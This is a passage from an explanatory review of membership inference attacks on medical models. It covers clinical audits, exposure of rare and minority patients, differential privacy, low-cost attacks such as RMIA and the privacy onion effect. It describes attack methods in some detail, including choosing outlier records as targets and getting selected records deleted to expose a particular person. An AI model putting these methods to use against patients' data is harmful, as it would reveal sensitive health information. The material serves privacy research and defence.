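If ten records in a dataset of 10,000 are like the atypical one, the average AUC is 0.5567, compared with 0.5562 if all were typical, so the ten people barely change the average. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is dangerous.

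Reporting how many training records an attack catches at a very low false-alarm rate is better than reporting overall accuracy, but the result is still usually an average over records. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which an attack with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 caught one record 99.9% of the time but averaged 4% across the dataset.

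### An audit of seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues' audit, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers X-rays, skin photographs, images of the back of the eye, mammograms, electrocardiograms (heart traces) and emergency department records. The last column of the table gives each model's diagnostic AUC, which measures how well the model does its medical task, not the attack's success.

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the model predicts | Diagnostic AUC |
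|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | The same 14 | 0.851 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | Unknown | Non-tumour, benign or malignant | 0.872 |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Seven diagnoses | 0.817 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.936 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Five heart categories | 0.916 |
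| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency records | 201,213 | Hospital admission | 0.815 |

For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 networks of about 1.5 million parameters each, taking the usual steps against overfitting. Each network was trained on a random half of the patients, so each patient's records were used to train about 100 networks and left out of about 100. They had first selected individual records at random instead of patients. This underestimated the risk to people with several similar records, probably because a network trained without one of a patient's scans had often been trained on another. In the final design, each network was trained on either all of a patient's records or none.

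An attacker who detects any one of a patient's records learns that the patient was in the training data, so each patient's score is the highest attack AUC among their records. Pooled over whole datasets, attack results were little better than guessing, but every dataset had a small subset of highly exposed patients, some with scores close to 1. Pooled success at very low false-alarm rates did not adequately reveal these patients either.

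One reason the scores run high is that each is the maximum of several AUC estimates. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.04 for an unexposed record, so the highest of 18 estimates will be around 0.57 by chance alone. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) repeated the 200-model design on two chest X-ray collections, using small classifiers on top of existing networks. When membership was assigned at random, so that there was nothing to detect, 1% of patients still scored above about 0.61. A score of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of exposure, but chance cannot plausibly produce 0.95.

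The number of records a patient had accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation in these maximum scores. When Askari and Golnari instead used the average score across a patient's records, or the score of one random record, the figure fell to 4% or less in every model but one. The maximum is appropriate when an attacker has a patient's whole file and can look for the most revealing scan. If the attacker has only one X-ray, the relevant measure is the AUC of that X-ray.

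Second, all 200 models draw on the same pool of patients. Any two share about half their training data, so their answers vary less than those of models trained on separate datasets. This makes the bell curves too narrow and the AUC too high. Jälkö and colleagues show that a simple correction is to double both variances when each model trains on half of a fixed pool. If the logits in the worked example had come from models trained this way, the correction would lower the atypical record's AUC from 0.98 to 0.93 and the typical record's from 0.56 to 0.54. It would lower an AUC of 0.999 only to 0.986.

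This correction worked well on images of tissue samples but adjusted too much on a table of personal data, because some of the variation comes from the training procedure and does not shrink as overlap increases. The right figures for the clinical audit probably lie between the published and fully corrected ones. Fewer patients would then be above 0.95, but the contrast between the few highly exposed patients and the rest would not change.

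Each score is also an average over possible training runs, so a patient may be more or less detectable in the one model a hospital releases. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the records flagged as most vulnerable at very low false-alarm rates vary a good deal from run to run, although the overall ranking stays informative. A hospital that audits its model once and removes the flagged patients could therefore miss other vulnerable patients.

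### Larger models expose more patients

Knolle and colleagues next trained networks of increasing size on the skin photographs. Because this dataset has no patient identifiers, they treated each image as a separate patient.

| Network | Share of patients with AUC of 0.95 or more | Rough number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | None | 0 |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 |
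| Vision transformer, images of 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| Vision transformer, images of 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

Diagnostic performance also improved greatly, so a developer would be tempted to choose the model in the last row. The table shows that exposure can grow a hundredfold between two plausible choices of model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having more parameters, because the experiment changed several things at once. The last network has a different design from the first two, had already trained on more than 14 million everyday photographs, and uses sharper images than the network in the row above. The settings for all the networks also came from a search on the smallest one.

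On CheXpert, Knolle and colleagues found a similar trend at lower levels of exposure. The transformers were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks, so their extra exposure did not benefit patients. The researchers conclude from the overall pattern that a trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Feldman's theorem supports this for models close to the best possible, but many real models could reduce exposure without performing worse.

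Askari and Golnari froze RAD-DINO, a network already trained on large X-ray collections, and trained only a small classifier on top. With the simplest classifier, the pooled attack AUC on CheXpert was 0.694, and 1.4% of patients scored 0.9 or more. With a larger classifier trained for 30 passes through the data, the attack AUC was 0.907 and 59.6% of patients scored 0.9 or more. Diagnostic AUC was nearly the same for both, at 0.772 for the simplest classifier and 0.766 for the larger one. Cutting the larger classifier's training to five passes brought the attack AUC back to 0.694 with no loss in diagnostic performance.

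RAD-DINO's earlier training had included CheXpert images, which complicates that comparison, but the same ordering appeared on a second collection of X-rays. On that collection, shorter training with another frozen network lowered diagnostic AUC by about 0.02.

### Who appears among the most exposed 1%

To compare groups, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUC in each dataset and checked whether any group was overrepresented among them. The last column of the table shows the chance, calculated from their figures, that a record from each group falls in this top 1%, compared with 1% for an average record.

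| Dataset | Group | Change from expected share | Chance of being in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes | +126% | 2.3% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Patients with a cancer diagnosis | +18% | 1.2% |
| EMBED | Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| EMBED | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
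| EMBED | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
| EMBED | Mammograms with benign findings | +60% | 1.6% |

Even in the groups with large increases, most records are outside the top 1%. A Medicaid patient's record was more than twice as likely as average to be in the top 1%, but about 98 in 100 Medicaid records were outside it. Records are ranked within each dataset, so one in the top 1% can still have a modest AUC if the whole dataset has little exposure.

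Developers trained the mammogram models only to predict breast density, without labels marking which images showed a possible tumour. Images with suspicious findings still left unusually strong traces in the models. A rare condition can therefore expose a patient through a model that was not trained to detect it.

Most of the differences were statistically significant, but their causes are uncertain. Knolle and colleagues warn that the racial differences in the mammography data probably reflect differences in breast density. They compared one characteristic at a time, so the Medicaid figure could also reflect age or the reasons people came to the emergency department. For the chest X-rays, they could not test whether differences between diseases were significant, because one image can show several diseases.

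The researchers suggest that group size explains part of the pattern. For each group, they computed a Pearson residual, $(O-E)/\sqrt{E}$, where $O$ is the number of the group's records in the top 1% and $E$ is the number expected. Large positive residuals occurred mostly in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset's records. Residuals tended to be smaller in larger groups, but the correlation was only weak to moderate.

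Part of that correlation may be arithmetic. A group with 80% of the records can exceed its expected share by at most 25%, while a group with 5% can exceed it by up to 1,900%, so the largest excesses will tend to be in small groups. That doesn't explain why small groups so often exceed their expected share rather than fall below it. Group size may matter in itself, or it may be correlated with something else, such as how unusual the images are.

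### What differential privacy changed

Knolle and colleagues also used record-level differential privacy to train models on the heart traces and the mammograms, testing several values of epsilon. Patients' exposure fell as epsilon got smaller, including for the most exposed patients.

A differential privacy guarantee caps the AUC of any record it covers. With $\delta$ at zero, the ceiling is $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 0.73 for $\varepsilon=1$, 0.98 for $\varepsilon=4$ and 0.9997 for $\varepsilon=8$. Knolle and colleagues calculated lower ceilings from the particular noise their training added. In most cases no patient exceeded these ceilings, even though many had contributed several records, but some patients did at $\varepsilon=1$.

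The differential privacy guarantee covers one record, while the experiment added or removed all of a patient's records together, so the excess does not mean that differential privacy failed. Noise in the maximum score may also account for some of the excess, because chance alone can push a score past a low ceiling. Knolle and colleagues conclude that fully protecting every patient requires patient-level guarantees that are stronger than researchers had thought necessary. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues had reported preliminary evidence that guarantees too weak to be meaningful in theory might be enough to stop LiRA, but they measured the attack's success over whole datasets.

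The audit is a poor guide to how much this protection reduces accuracy, because the researchers saved computing time by choosing the training settings once, for the very weak guarantee of $\varepsilon=100$, and reusing them for the strong ones. They expect that separate tuning would improve diagnosis. They also point out that federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker only needs the finished model.

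### Cheaper attacks with fewer reference models

Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA kept improving up to about 64 reference models and got worse quickly with fewer, so an attacker would need enough data and money to train dozens of medical models. Two later findings weaken this objection to the attack's practicality.

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, present the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which works with one or two reference models. It makes up for the missing models by comparing the target record $x$ with many other records $z$ from a similar population:

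$$\text{score}(x)=\text{share of records } z \text{ for which } \frac{\Pr(x\mid\theta)\,/\,\Pr(x)}{\Pr(z\mid\theta)\,/\,\Pr(z)}\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here $\Pr(x\mid\theta)$ is the target model's confidence in the correct answer for $x$, $\Pr(x)$ is the average confidence of the reference models, and $\gamma \ge 1$ sets how strict the comparison is. Suppose the reference models average 60% confidence on an X-ray and the target model has 90%, a ratio of 1.5. If the ratio is about 1 for nearly all other X-rays, the target model's relative confidence on this one is suspiciously high, and the score is close to 1.

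With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached a pooled AUC of 0.69 and LiRA reached 0.53. With 254 reference models, both reached 0.72. RMIA was also worse at identifying members with near certainty when it used only one reference model. At one false alarm per 10,000, it caught 1.2% of members, compared with 4.3% when it used 254.

The most exposed records also need fewer reference models to attack. In *Why Train More?*, Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023) prove that, for an attacker who knows the rest of the training data, the gap between the share of members caught and the share of non-members wrongly flagged can be at least as large as the record's memorization score. In their experiments, they added a small number of images from other datasets to a standard one. For the most memorized of these images, an attack with fewer than 20 reference models caught every member while wrongly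 flagging one non-member in 1,000. Matching this on randomly chosen images often took more than 200 reference models. The average number of models an attack needs therefore overstates the number needed to attack the people most at risk. However, many of the added images were not especially exposed, so a record that looks unusual is not always easy to attack.

Knolle and colleagues used RMIA to attack two chest X-ray models publicly available in the software library TorchXrayVision, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Their only reference model was a third from the same library, trained on the Spanish dataset PadChest. They took 25,000 X-rays from each American dataset and used each set as members for the model trained on that dataset and as non-members for the other. The pooled AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

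The attack had only modest success, though it required almost no resources. Members and non-members came from different hospitals, and a model may be more confident about X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, whether or not it trained on those particular images. Some of the success could therefore come from recognizing the hospital. Knolle and colleagues note that this means the results are not comparable with the standard test, but that a real attacker would face the same mixture. With only one copy of each public model, the experiment could not produce the individual scores that the main audit did, so nobody knows how exposed particular patients are in these two models.

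### What the attacker must already hold

The audit's main figures assume that the attacker has the complete record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tests general-purpose models trained on electronic health records. It argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk by itself, since the attacker must already know a good deal about the person. In its tests, the researchers could not clearly tell members from non-members even when they supplied 1,024 tokens (the small units into which such models split a record) of each person's history. The paper suggests measuring how little information an attacker needs to succeed.

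Similarly, Knolle and colleagues blanked out parts of the target records. In the emergency department test described earlier, the attacker had 20 of the model's 64 inputs. In another test, the attacker had only the ten inputs that best predict admission. For the heart traces, the attacker had short snippets of the recording or just one of its 12 leads. Success generally fell there too, but some patients still had high AUCs with the single lead.

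In these tests, the researchers set missing values to zero, and the simulated attacker still knew the correct outcome for each record. An attacker might do better by filling in plausible values but would do worse if they had to guess the outcome.

Membership inference attacks can also wrongly flag people who resemble somebody in the training data. To find such look-alikes, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, searched a second photograph collection for the images closest to those an attack had flagged. On one CIFAR-10 network, LiRA's false-alarm rate was 0.011% on ordinary non-members and 103 times higher, or about 1.1%, on the look-alikes. On another network, it rose from 0.034% to about 1.1%. They conclude that these attacks identify memorized subpopulations more reliably than the exact record. The networks were heavily overfitted, with 97–98%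 accuracy on their training images and only 58% and 75% on new ones, so the size of the effect may differ in a well-trained medical model.

In the clinical audit, the models trained without a given patient's records were still trained on those of about half of the other patients, including about half of that patient's look-alikes. The look-alikes' influence is already part of the "out" curve, and it lowers the patient's AUC if it is strong. A real attacker's reference data may contain no look-alikes. The attacker could then mistake one person with a rare condition for another, and an insurer acting on the result would penalize someone whose records were not in the model's training data.

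## What makes one record easier to identify than another

A patient is harder to detect in training data that contains more records like theirs. In hospital data, unusual records, rare diseases and small groups tend to occur together, so comparing groups of patients can't show which one makes a patient easier to detect. Experiments that change one property at a time are more informative, although several use everyday photographs rather than patient records.

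### Small groups

*Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2019), an early test of group size, varied the share of car photographs in CIFAR-10 between 1% and 10% and measured how often an attack correctly guessed whether a car photograph was in the training data. At 10%, the same share as every other category, the cars were less exposed than the average image. At 5% or below they were more exposed than average, and the gap grew as their share shrank. The pictures were ordinary cars, so the change came from their smaller number. With fewer cars to learn from, the network's answer on each one depends more on that picture.

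Categories also start at different levels of exposure. Cars, for example, became more exposed than the other categories only after about half the cars were removed.

Truex and colleagues also trained a network to predict race and gender from photographs of faces. The attack was right 89.9% of the time for people from racial minorities and 62.8% of the time for white people. For women, who supplied less than a quarter of the images, it was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 68.2% for men. This is weaker evidence about the effect of group size, because the groups differ in more than size. These groups were also the labels the network had to learn, whereas a medical model usually predicts a disease.

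### Distance from similar records

Group size is a crude measure of how well a person is hidden, since a member of a large group can still be unlike everyone else in it. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, looked for the images that remain exposed after the usual steps against overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on large parameters and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. This raised test accuracy from 87.9% to 91.8%. They then picked out the images that an attack could still identify as training data at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

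On a two-dimensional map of the network's internal features, most of the exposed images lay at the edge of their category's cluster. The researchers also highlighted the pixels behind each prediction. The network relied on features typical of the category for images near the centre, but for the exposed ones it often relied on incidental details that help with few other pictures, such as a red net in front of a cat or the people riding on a truck.

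The study gives qualified support to the idea that distance matters. Its "non-overfitted" network classified 99.85% of its training images correctly, eight percentage points more than for new images. By Feldman's result, that gap corresponds to an average memorization score of about 0.08, so the network had still memorized a good deal. The attack used one cut-off for every image, so it probably missed some exposed records. The map also reduces many dimensions to two, which distorts distances.

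Khalil and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about which images are at risk. They count noisy and unclear images among the exposed ones, but also suggest that such images may resist attack and that clear images with atypical features are the most vulnerable. The second description fits better with the earlier finding that hard examples and outliers differ.

Attackers can use the distance between records to choose their targets. Jebreel and colleagues describe an attack that compares records by the features a network extracts from them, selects the 10% farthest from their nearest neighbours and tests only those. An attacker with a large stolen file could use the same method to choose which patients to target.

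### Distinctive images

Rarity does not seem to be the main cause of memorization. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues (2026) studied medical foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, after fine-tuning them on patient images. For each test record, they compared the loss of a model trained with the record to that of an otherwise identical model trained without it. Every combination of network and dataset showed memorization, but the rarest class was not the most memorized.

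Researchers also changed the appearance of images without changing how many there were. In a dataset with equally common classes, turning images grey raised the memorization measure from 0.004 to 0.480. This measure is a difference in loss, so 0.480 does not mean 48%, but the increase is large and group size cannot explain it. When they turned images grey in two classes of about equal rarity, memorization rose in one and fell in the other. A plausible explanation is that a grey picture stands out among coloured ones, whereas losing its colour can make an oddly coloured picture less unusual.

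These results are compatible with the car experiment. Truex and colleagues changed the number of pictures while keeping their kind the same, and Parampottupadam and colleagues did the reverse. Both changes affected exposure, so a common but odd-looking class can be more exposed than a rare but ordinary-looking one. Pretraining may also weaken the effect of rarity in these models.

A patient's image can be distinctive for reasons unrelated to their health. Someone with a common disease might be exposed because their scan came from an old machine or a technician saved it in an unusual format.

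Parampottupadam and colleagues also tested DP-LoRA as a defence. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters while leaving the original ones fixed. DP-LoRA trains the added parameters with differential privacy. At $\varepsilon=1$, it reduced leakage from the most memorized class by 90%, with usable accuracy on focused diagnostic tasks. The protection came from the noise added for differential privacy, not from the smaller number of trainable parameters, so developers shouldn't assume that ordinary LoRA protects patients in the same way. The 90% figure is for a whole class, so it doesn't show how much protection the most exposed patient in that class received.

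### Demographic information in the model

Networks trained on chest X-rays can often predict a patient's sex, age and self-reported race, even though doctors cannot see race in the image. A model that holds this information might make patients easier to single out. If so, removing it would help with both privacy and fairness.

Askari and Golnari tested this in November 2026. They took three existing networks that turn an X-ray into a list of 512 or 768 numbers. BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images with text, DINOv2 on general images, and RAD-DINO on radiology images. The researchers froze the networks and trained 200 small classifiers, called heads, on the numbers, each using a random half of 10,500 patients. They also trained a simple classifier to predict each patient's sex, race or age group from the same numbers, and used its confidence in the correct answer to measure how strongly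 the network encoded that trait.

How strongly a network encoded a patient's demographics did not predict how exposed the patient was, even though the networks encoded a lot of demographic information. With RAD-DINO, the AUC on the CheXpert collection was 1.00 for predicting sex, 0.90 for age and 0.78 for race. Askari and Golnari ran 72 comparisons on CheXpert, covering different networks, heads and characteristics, and adjusted for the number of records per patient, the number of findings, the distance to similar patients and group size. No correlation exceeded 0.035 in either direction. All 72 comparisons also passed a test designed to show that an effect is negligible, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect.

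The results were slightly less consistent in a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, where six of the 28 comparisons failed the test. All six were for age and used the larger head trained for 30 passes. In these, patients whose age the network encoded more strongly were somewhat less exposed, the opposite of what one would fear.

The researchers then erased sex, race and age from the numbers with LEACE, a mathematical procedure designed to stop any linear classifier from recovering them. The attack AUC hardly changed. With RAD-DINO, it went from 0.694 to 0.695 for a linear head and from 0.907 to 0.913 for a larger one. A more flexible classifier could still predict sex almost perfectly after the erasure, with an AUC of 0.994, so the larger head could have kept using that information. The experiment is therefore more convincing for the linear head, although that result comes from a single run.

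Before erasure, the models wrongly called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure shrank this gap from 0.167 to 0.054 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO, while diagnostic AUC fell by about 0.01 to 0.02. Askari and Golnari conclude that developers should audit fairness and privacy separately, which seems right for this kind of model. They did not test networks fine-tuned end to end, where the result could differ.

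Clinical features predicted exposure better. The number of findings on the X-rays added up to 12 percentage points to the share of variation in exposure explained, rare findings and distance from similar patients added up to about 6, and support devices such as tubes added at most 2. When the researchers scored patients in ways that don't favour those with many records, everything they measured together explained between 7% and 30% of the variation. A hospital therefore could not reliably list its exposed patients from their charts and would have to measure exposure on the model itself.

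### Model size and length of training

A record's features determine which patients are most exposed, but the developer's choices strongly affect how many are. The earlier comparison of Askari and Golnari's linear and larger heads isolates the effect of those choices, because it changes only the head and keeps the X-rays and frozen network the same. The table adds two smaller heads, also for RAD-DINO on CheXpert. Hidden units are the head's internal nodes, and a head with more of them has more parameters.

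| Head | Passes through the data | Diagnostic AUC | Pooled attack AUC | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| 8 hidden units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.0% |
| 64 hidden units | 30 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| 512 hidden units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| 512 hidden units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

The smallest head leaked little but was much worse at diagnosis, while the one with 64 hidden units was close to the linear head on both measures. The largest head has about 400,000 parameters for some 16,000 training records, which is plenty to store details of individual patients, but it stored them mainly in the later passes. This is probably because the head mostly learns patterns that many patients share in the early passes, then mostly fits the records it still gets wrong.

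The linear head and the briefly trained large head had the same pooled attack AUC, but the large head exposed twice as many patients at 0.9 or above. These results come from one run per head.

Early stopping helps protect unusual records only if training ends before the model has fitted them. On a dataset of shopping histories, Khalil and colleagues found that early stopping raised test accuracy from 87.5% to 89.6% and lowered the attack AUC from 0.573 to 0.551. On CIFAR-10, it cut training time by almost half, but the attack AUC stayed at 0.60 because the network had already fitted 99.97% of its training images. Dropout combined with a penalty on large parameters lowered the AUC there to 0.56.

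Label smoothing, which developers often use to curb overconfidence, trains a network towards softened targets, such as 90% instead of 100% for the correct answer. In Khalil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it made the attack more successful, raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.67, possibly because it leaves a recognizable pattern in the network's answers on training images. All of these figures are averages over whole datasets.

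### The privacy onion effect

Khalil and colleagues recommend, as one option, deleting the few highly exposed records and retraining the model, and leave for future work whether this creates new risks. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) had already found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that it does. They measured the exposure of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images using 200,000 trained models, removed the 5,000 most exposed, and trained new models on the other 45,000.

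Before the removal, the attack caught 1.5% of members at one false alarm per 10,000. Deleting a tenth of the data would have cut that to 0.1% if the remaining images had stayed as safe as before. The attack still caught 0.6%, because many images that had been relatively safe were now exposed.

Suppose a dataset contains two patients with the same rare lung malformation. A model trained without the first patient has still learned from the second, so it does fairly well on the first patient's X-ray, and an attacker sees only a small difference between it and a model trained on both. If the second patient's record is deleted, the first becomes a singleton, and the model's answer on that X-ray depends heavily on whether the model was trained on it.

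Carlini and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Measurement error: two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- The smaller dataset: removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before.
- Spare capacity: they replaced the deleted images with 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100 with random labels, which should have used up any capacity the deletions had freed. This barely changed the exposure of the remaining images.
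- Duplicates: the effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicated images.

The third test is the most informative. The CIFAR-100 pictures were extreme outliers, but they resembled none of the remaining images and so did not protect them. The deleted images had protected others by resembling them.

To see how local the effect is, the researchers looked at the ten images whose exposure rose most, leaving out those with duplicates. They measured exposure by the attack's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. Removing all 5,000 images raised the average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80, so the attack went from being right 71% of the time to 90%. For each of the ten, removing only the 25 images that most affected it raised the advantage by 0.22 on average, more than half the increase from removing all 5,000.

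These ten were the worst cases, and they were already fairly exposed. For ten random images, removing the 25 most influential images raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42. For ten that had been almost perfectly safe, it rose from 0.02 to 0.14, though for some it reached 0.22. Most people's risk would therefore change little if a few others left a dataset, but some people could lose a lot of protection.

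### Deleting exposed patients

A hospital that deletes the records of its most exposed patients to protect everyone else can put some of the remaining patients at greater risk. Patients with similar rare conditions are the most likely to have protected each other, and the last one left in the data bears the most risk. This is not a reason to refuse a patient who asks to withdraw, because retraining without their record removes their risk from the new model.

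The hospital also can't rely on an old audit after the data change. Carlini and colleagues argue that an audit applies only to the exact dataset the model was trained on. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) makes the same point about tests that developers might use to show that a model is anonymous under European data protection guidelines. A patient whom a test finds safe today may be exposed after other people withdraw. The same can happen with machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen a record. An attacker who could get chosen records deleted might use this against a particular person. In one example, removing ten selected images raised the attack's accuracy on a target from 66% to 81%.

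Deleting outliers also reduces accuracy. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility, and Fairness in Image Classification* (2024) removed three layers of outliers and found newly exposed images among those that remained. It reports that the removal may increase bias, probably because the model becomes less accurate for underrepresented groups. Feldman's theory also predicts this loss of accuracy.

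The onion effect is stronger in some settings than in others. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) tested attacks on models that generate artificial tables of data. On one dataset, most attacks had little success once the outliers were removed, and the study concludes that the benefit of removing them depends on the dataset's properties. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) argues that the effect also depends on the training algorithm. It used a filter to protect a planted record during private training on handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon=10$, and no other image became nearly as exposed as the planted one had been. However, the planted record was a blank image unlike any of the digits, so its presence probably did not protect them. Filtering it out is therefore a weaker test than removing thousands of real outliers.

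Some alternatives keep the exposed records in the data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* describes a proposal that gives them less weight during training and adds noise to every step. It clearly reduced the risk on one benchmark without a significant loss of accuracy, though its developers measured the benefit with the same attack they had used to find the exposed records. Khalil and colleagues leave the model unchanged and blend each of its answers with the typical answer for its category. This lowered the attack AUC on their best CIFAR-10 network from 0.56 to 0.54 with no loss of accuracy. The method has no formal guarantee and cannot help if an attacker obtains the model itself.

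### What group size explains in clinical data

Knolle and colleagues found that small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records, though the correlation between a group's size and its degree of overrepresentation was only weak to moderate. This is roughly what we would expect if group size is an imperfect measure of how many similar records exist. Members of a small group usually have fewer close matches in the data, as in the car experiment, but their records can still resemble many from other groups.

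The mammograms illustrate both parts. Extremely dense and almost entirely fatty breasts are relatively uncommon in that dataset, but the dense ones were far more overrepresented. Differences in group size may explain some of that gap, but appearance probably matters too. Images with findings suspicious for cancer were the most overrepresented, which fits Parampottupadam and colleagues' result that a visual change can raise memorization even when the number of images stays the same.

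Askari and Golnari measured something different from Knolle and colleagues, so their result may be compatible with the differences that Knolle and colleagues found between racial groups. Askari and Golnari tested whether patients are more exposed when a network encodes their demographics more strongly. They adjusted for group size and looked at all patients, so they did not test whether one group has more members in the most exposed 1%. Their finding is evidence against the explanation that the group differences arise because the model encodes race or sex, but other explanations remain possible. Patients from different groups may differ in how ill they are when they have an X-ray, or in how often a technician takes it at the bedside. Knolle and colleagues also found differences by imaging protocol.

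Majority groups also have highly exposed members, because atypical records occur in every group. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 patients from a majority group, of whom 1% are highly exposed, and 1,000 from a minority group, of whom 3% are. Minority patients are three times as likely to be highly exposed, but 90 of the 120 highly exposed patients belong to the majority group. If the hospital protected only the minority group, it would leave those 90 patients unprotected.

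The developer's choices can extend high exposure beyond people with rare conditions or unusual scans to most patients, as happened with Askari and Golnari's largest head after 30 passes.

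## What generative models reveal about unusual people

A diagnostic model returns a few probabilities, so an attacker who queries it learns mainly whether a person's record was in the training data. A generative model produces text, images or whole health records, and some of that output can be copied directly from one person's record, so an attacker may also recover its contents.

Suppose a hospital has trained a text model on its doctors' notes, and only one patient in them has a particular metabolic disorder. An attacker might get at that patient's data in different ways:

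- Verbatim extraction: the model reproduces a passage from the notes word for word, and the attacker had never seen it.
- Completion: the attacker has part of the record, such as the first page of a referral letter, and the model supplies the rest.
- Attribute inference: the attacker knows a few facts about the patient and uses the model to guess a hidden one, such as an HIV infection.

A long verbatim passage is good evidence that the model memorized it, because chance can't explain dozens of matching words. A correct completion of a referral letter is weaker evidence, since many such letters continue in much the same way. A correct guess about a patient's HIV status may involve no memorization, since a doctor with the same facts, or a model that never trained on this patient's data, might guess the same.

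### Tests on a model of health records

Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues tried to separate these cases in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They studied EHRMamba2, a model trained on the public hospital dataset MIMIC-IV. The model reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and generates the codes likely to come next.

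In the first test, the model was given the beginnings of about 3,000 training patients' histories, and the next 100 codes it generated were compared with the real ones. The match was closer when the model was given more codes. But the best matches were short sequences of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, which would tell an attacker very little. The model also generated rare codes less often than they occurred in the training data.

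The researchers next tested for sensitive diagnoses: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse, and mental illness. They removed any code directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations for each patient, and counted how often the diagnosis appeared. The AUCs in the table are for predicting the diagnosis, not for detecting membership. The last column gives the number of prompts for which the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of continuations.

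| What the attacker supplies | AUC, infectious disease | AUC, substance abuse | AUC, mental illness | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 63 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 60 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 387 |

With 50 codes, the model was correct on 41% to 72% of the prompts it flagged, depending on the type of condition, although only about 5% to 7% of patients had each type. It flagged at most 11% of the affected patients.

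Tonekaboni and colleagues describe this as leakage that grows with the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who knows more can learn more, but that isn't evidence of memorization, because a model that had memorized nobody would also guess better with a longer history. The table has no matching figures for patients outside the training data, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on membership.

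Two of the researchers' cases show why it matters whether the prompt itself justifies a prediction. In one, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. This was reasonable because such counts are common in people with HIV. In the other, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who came to the emergency department and soon went home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, and the researchers flagged the case because they saw nothing in the prompt to justify it. But a doctor might also suspect alcohol from these details, so the case is ambiguous.

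A proposed perturbation test checks whether a model's sensitive prediction relies on one person's record. It changes details that identify the person, such as age or a rare code, and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. If the sensitive prediction disappears, the model was probably relying on that person's record. The test was tried on a toy model with a deliberately built-in memorized rule that any sequence starting with the digits 0 and 1 led to a rare digit. The rare digit appeared in every sequence generated from that start, and in about 2.5% after the first digit was changed.

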